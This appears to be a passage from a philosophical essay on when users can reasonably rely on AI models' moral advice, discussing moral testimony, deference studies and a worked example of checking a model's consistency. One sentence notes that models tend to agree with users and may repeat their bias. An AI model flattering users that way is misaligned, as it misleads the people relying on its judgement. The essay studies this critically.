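| Original model | 95% | 97% | |
| Retrained, result A | 92% | 96% | It didn't need the deleted verdicts |
| Retrained, result B | 54% | 96% | It relied on them further than understanding requires |
| Retrained, result C | 54% | 58% | It no longer understands the cases |

A further model, trained without an equal amount of unrelated text, would show whether the loss of text by itself made a difference.

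None of the studies of moral verdicts described so far ran this test, which would be expensive for a large model. Result A would leave some doubt, because the model might have used a general rule that the researchers had failed to delete. Text can also convey a verdict without stating it. If the crew in a novel never speak to their captain again, it is fairly clear that they blame him, and finding and removing every story like that would be very hard.

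## When is it reasonable to rely on a model's answer?

Whether a model *knows* that the surgeon may not operate is a separate question from whether a user can reasonably believe its answer. Someone who sees that a thermometer reads minus five can reasonably put on a coat, even though the thermometer has no knowledge of the weather. Similarly, a model may lack beliefs, understanding or anything else that knowledge requires, but a user could still learn from it if its answers were reliable enough and she had good reason to think so.

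Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two views of what makes something an authority. On one view, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements. On the other, it only has to be in a better position to supply reliable information. Lange prefers the second because some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. This argument is a little hasty, since a defender of the first view can reply that we rely on those systems as instruments rather than as authorities. On either view, the user needs evidence that the system is reliable.

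### What would a user have to check?

Cummins's calibration problem also applies to moral advisers. A manufacturer can test a thermometer in melting ice because the temperature of melting ice is known, but, as Sarah McGrath points out, we can't identify good moral advisers just by marking their answers to controversial questions.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that nobody chooses a doctor by asking controversial medical questions either. If patients could check the answers, the questions wouldn't be controversial. And if I can't independently check my friend's moral judgement, I can't independently check my own, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer mine.

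Sliwa thinks we need only a reason to believe an adviser is reliable on the question at hand. We may have seen him judge well before, or know that he has thought about the matter. Someone we trust may have recommended him, or he may have given sensible answers to related questions.

Some of this also applies to models. A user can ask a model twenty related questions in an hour, including minimal pairs, more than she could reasonably ask of a friend. But a few good answers are weaker evidence of good judgment in a model than in a friend, because we know roughly which human abilities go together, whereas models can do well in one situation and badly in the next. High ratings from other users are also weak evidence, since they may only show that people like the advice.

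Sliwa gives two good reasons to trust someone else's moral judgement over our own: we may be biased, or the other person may be better at making the relevant distinction. A model has no personal stake in a family quarrel. But it usually has only the user's account of the quarrel, and models tend to agree with users, so it may repeat the user's bias.

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

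Even if the user has checked all this and the model is reliable, some philosophers would still want her to hesitate. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses "pure" moral testimony, which is a moral verdict given without reasons. If Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so, she may come to know that it is, but she won't understand why. For Hills, that understanding consists of the abilities to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about similar cases. Eleanor needs practice to acquire them, as she would to learn to swim.

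Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit a person deserves. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Sliwa thinks moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. In one of her cases, an engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect more money from the richer set of parents. They rely on the friend's moral judgement, which seems fine. Other cases do seem wrong, but not because they involve moral testimony. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, but since he doesn't, he ought to ask. In another case, Eleanor's mistake is to settle a controversial question by asking one friend, when another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite.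 She would be just as unwise to trust one expert on whether a disputed painting is by Monet.

A nurse might ask a model that is right about 95% of questions in hospital ethics whether to hide a diagnosis from a patient, as his daughter has requested. If the model's answer is no and the nurse can't see why, then on Sliwa's view she should accept it unless equally good judges disagree about the question. On Hills's view, she may gain knowledge, but she won't be able to explain her decision to the daughter, or know whether the same answer applies to another patient who asks *not* to hear his own diagnosis. She could ask the model about that case too, but only while she has access to it.

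The two views are closer than they look. Hills accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to follow a reliable adviser. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us knowledge at most, but denies that ignoring it would help us understand more. That seems right, since the nurse wouldn't understand the case any better if she hadn't asked.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deferring to others on moral questions looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone who is no more likely to be right than we are. If so, relying on a model should look less suspicious once we have shown that it judges these questions better than its user does, though this is hard to show.

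The nurse can also ask the model to give reasons for its verdict. Those reasons may not be what produced the verdict, but she can still judge whether they are good. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential.

### One reason among others

According to preemptionism, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, a reliable model's verdict should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument is that when an authority is right more often than she is, letting her own reasons interfere will lead her to make more mistakes. Lange instead defends a total evidence view, on which the user adds the model's answer to the reasons she already has.

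An example shows where the views differ. Suppose a model is right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, the user is right about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

When she and the model agree, the chance that the model is right is about 95%. Preemptionism would leave her 90% confident in the model's answer whether they agree or disagree. The argument for preemptionism is right that she should side with the model in both cases, but her own opinion should still affect how confident she is. It can also help change which answer she should accept. If she disagrees with the model and two friends who are as reliable as she is independently share her view, the chance that the model is right falls to about 41%.

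Lange worries that replacing one's reasons with a system's verdict encourages people to treat it as infallible, and that experts who do so may lose their skills. On his account, a user should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of these conditions:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
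- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she defers, so when none of the conditions holds, Lange's advice is hard to tell apart from preemptionism in practice. But with moral questions, at least one condition nearly always holds. Nobody has validated a model on disputed moral questions, many models' verdicts change with the wording, and a user almost always knows something about her situation that she didn't type. Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, but mentions that narrow medical-imaging systems can come close.

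### What people do with a model's advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of how people in the UK respond to moral advice. The studies used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the advice.

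In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. The advice favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their answers.

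In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with a model called "AdviceAI", and then answered the dilemma again with its advice displayed. The researchers had instructed the model to give some participants useless replies during the chat, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants who got useless replies rated the model's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those who got useful replies rated it at 38.

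Answers moved by 18.5 points on average, counting shifts in either direction. The researchers' estimates imply that selfish advice produced a net shift of about 18 points towards selfishness, whether AdviceAI's earlier replies had been useful or absurd. Altruistic advice produced a smaller shift towards altruism, about 6 points after useful replies and 11 after absurd ones, but that difference was not significant.

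People might have ignored AdviceAI's record because they were judging its reasons on their merits. The third study tested this explanation with 663 people, using only selfish advice. The first figure in the table is calculated from the reported averages.

| Advice | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Recommendation with plausible reasons | About 10 points towards the selfish option |
| Recommendation with a neutral summary of the dilemma | 7 points towards the selfish option |
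| Recommendation with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient | 7 points towards the altruistic option |

Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between giving plausible reasons and giving none, and conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough". Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a short justification made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing someone.

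This is good evidence that a recommendation without reasons can change people's answers, but weaker evidence that reasons don't matter. The study might have missed a real difference of three points. The "plausible" reasons were also not very good. One was that the uncle would understand a smart financial move, and a thoughtful reader might well give that no weight. No group read the summary without a recommendation, so rereading the dilemma may itself have changed some answers.

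Even so, the second study gives reason to doubt that users will follow Lange's account. The participants had plain evidence that AdviceAI was unreliable, and they noticed it, but this had no detectable effect on how far they followed its advice.

### Advice that makes people think

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, propose designing moral advisers to discourage deference. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it's raining and she can take his word for it, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" issues moral instructions for users to follow, while an "inspiration machine" offers questions and considerations that help them make up their own minds.

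A source doesn't need to know anything to inspire someone. Suppose Rahij often jokes that Sonja has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a mistake. She has learned something from him, although he didn't know about the mistake. A model's question could help a user in the same way even if the model knew nothing about ethics.

They also worry that people who always follow instructions will lose their moral skills, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may never learn their way around. They cite *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022), which rejects the usual explanations of what is wrong with moral deference but still defends a moderate pessimism about it. On Fileva's view, people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and those who don't are free-riding on everyone else. This worry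 is greater when millions of people consult the same model, because if they all defer to it, fewer will notice when it is wrong.

A user who turns to a model only for inspiration still needs it to be reliable. Sonja usually laughs off Rahij's joke, but she would check her figures if a trained statistician asked the same question. A user likewise needs some reason to think a model's questions are worth her time. The model's selection of considerations can also steer her. And some people need to be told what to do, like the man beside the lake, who has already considered both the child and the suit and still can't decide.

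### Asking twice about a colleague

Nora finds out that her colleague Paul signed for two safety checks on a machine without doing them. Nobody got hurt. She and Paul are competing for the same promotion, so she has good reason to distrust her own judgement. She describes the situation to a model and asks, "Should I report Paul instead of keeping this to myself?" The model answers very confidently that she should.

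She then starts a new conversation, so the model's earlier answer isn't part of its input. She gives the same facts and asks, "Should I keep this to myself instead of reporting Paul?" Only "no" would be consistent with the model's first answer.

Suppose Nora was undecided before she asked. She also has reason to think that the model is right about 80% of such questions in either wording, and that it contradicts itself on 20% of them. By the earlier formula for paired wordings, both answers are then wrong on 10% of the questions and both right on 70%. If the verdicts agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

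70 / (70 + 10) = 87.5%

If the model's two answers conflict, either could be correct, and Nora's confidence goes back to 50%. If the model contradicted itself on only 2% of questions, agreement would raise her confidence only from 80% to 81%, because she could almost always have predicted the second answer from the first.

Nora doesn't have the 80% figure. Without it, she can't tell how confident to be from the consistency of the model's answers, since a model that recommends reporting everybody would also be consistent. She could learn more by changing the story.

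| What happens next | What it should do to Nora's confidence in reporting Paul |
|---|---|
| The model gives the same verdict in the new wording | Raise it a little |
| It gives the opposite verdict on the same facts | Return it to where it was before she asked |
| It reverses its verdict when she says she would rather not report him | Lower it towards where it was before she asked, because her first description may also have hinted at what she wanted |
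| It reverses its verdict when she adds that Paul has already told their manager | Lower it, because this fact matters |
| It still recommends reporting him in a version where he did the checks but forgot to sign | Return it to where it was before she asked |
| It answers that the verdict depends on the firm's rules | Leave it open until she has read the rules |

The replies may also mention something Nora hadn't thought of, such as who else uses the machine. She can judge for herself how much that matters, even if the model contradicts itself about what she should do.

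How confident she needs to be depends on what could go wrong. If the machine might injure someone tomorrow, she shouldn't wait until she is 87.5% sure. If it is out of use and she isn't certain that Paul skipped the checks, she can ask him first.
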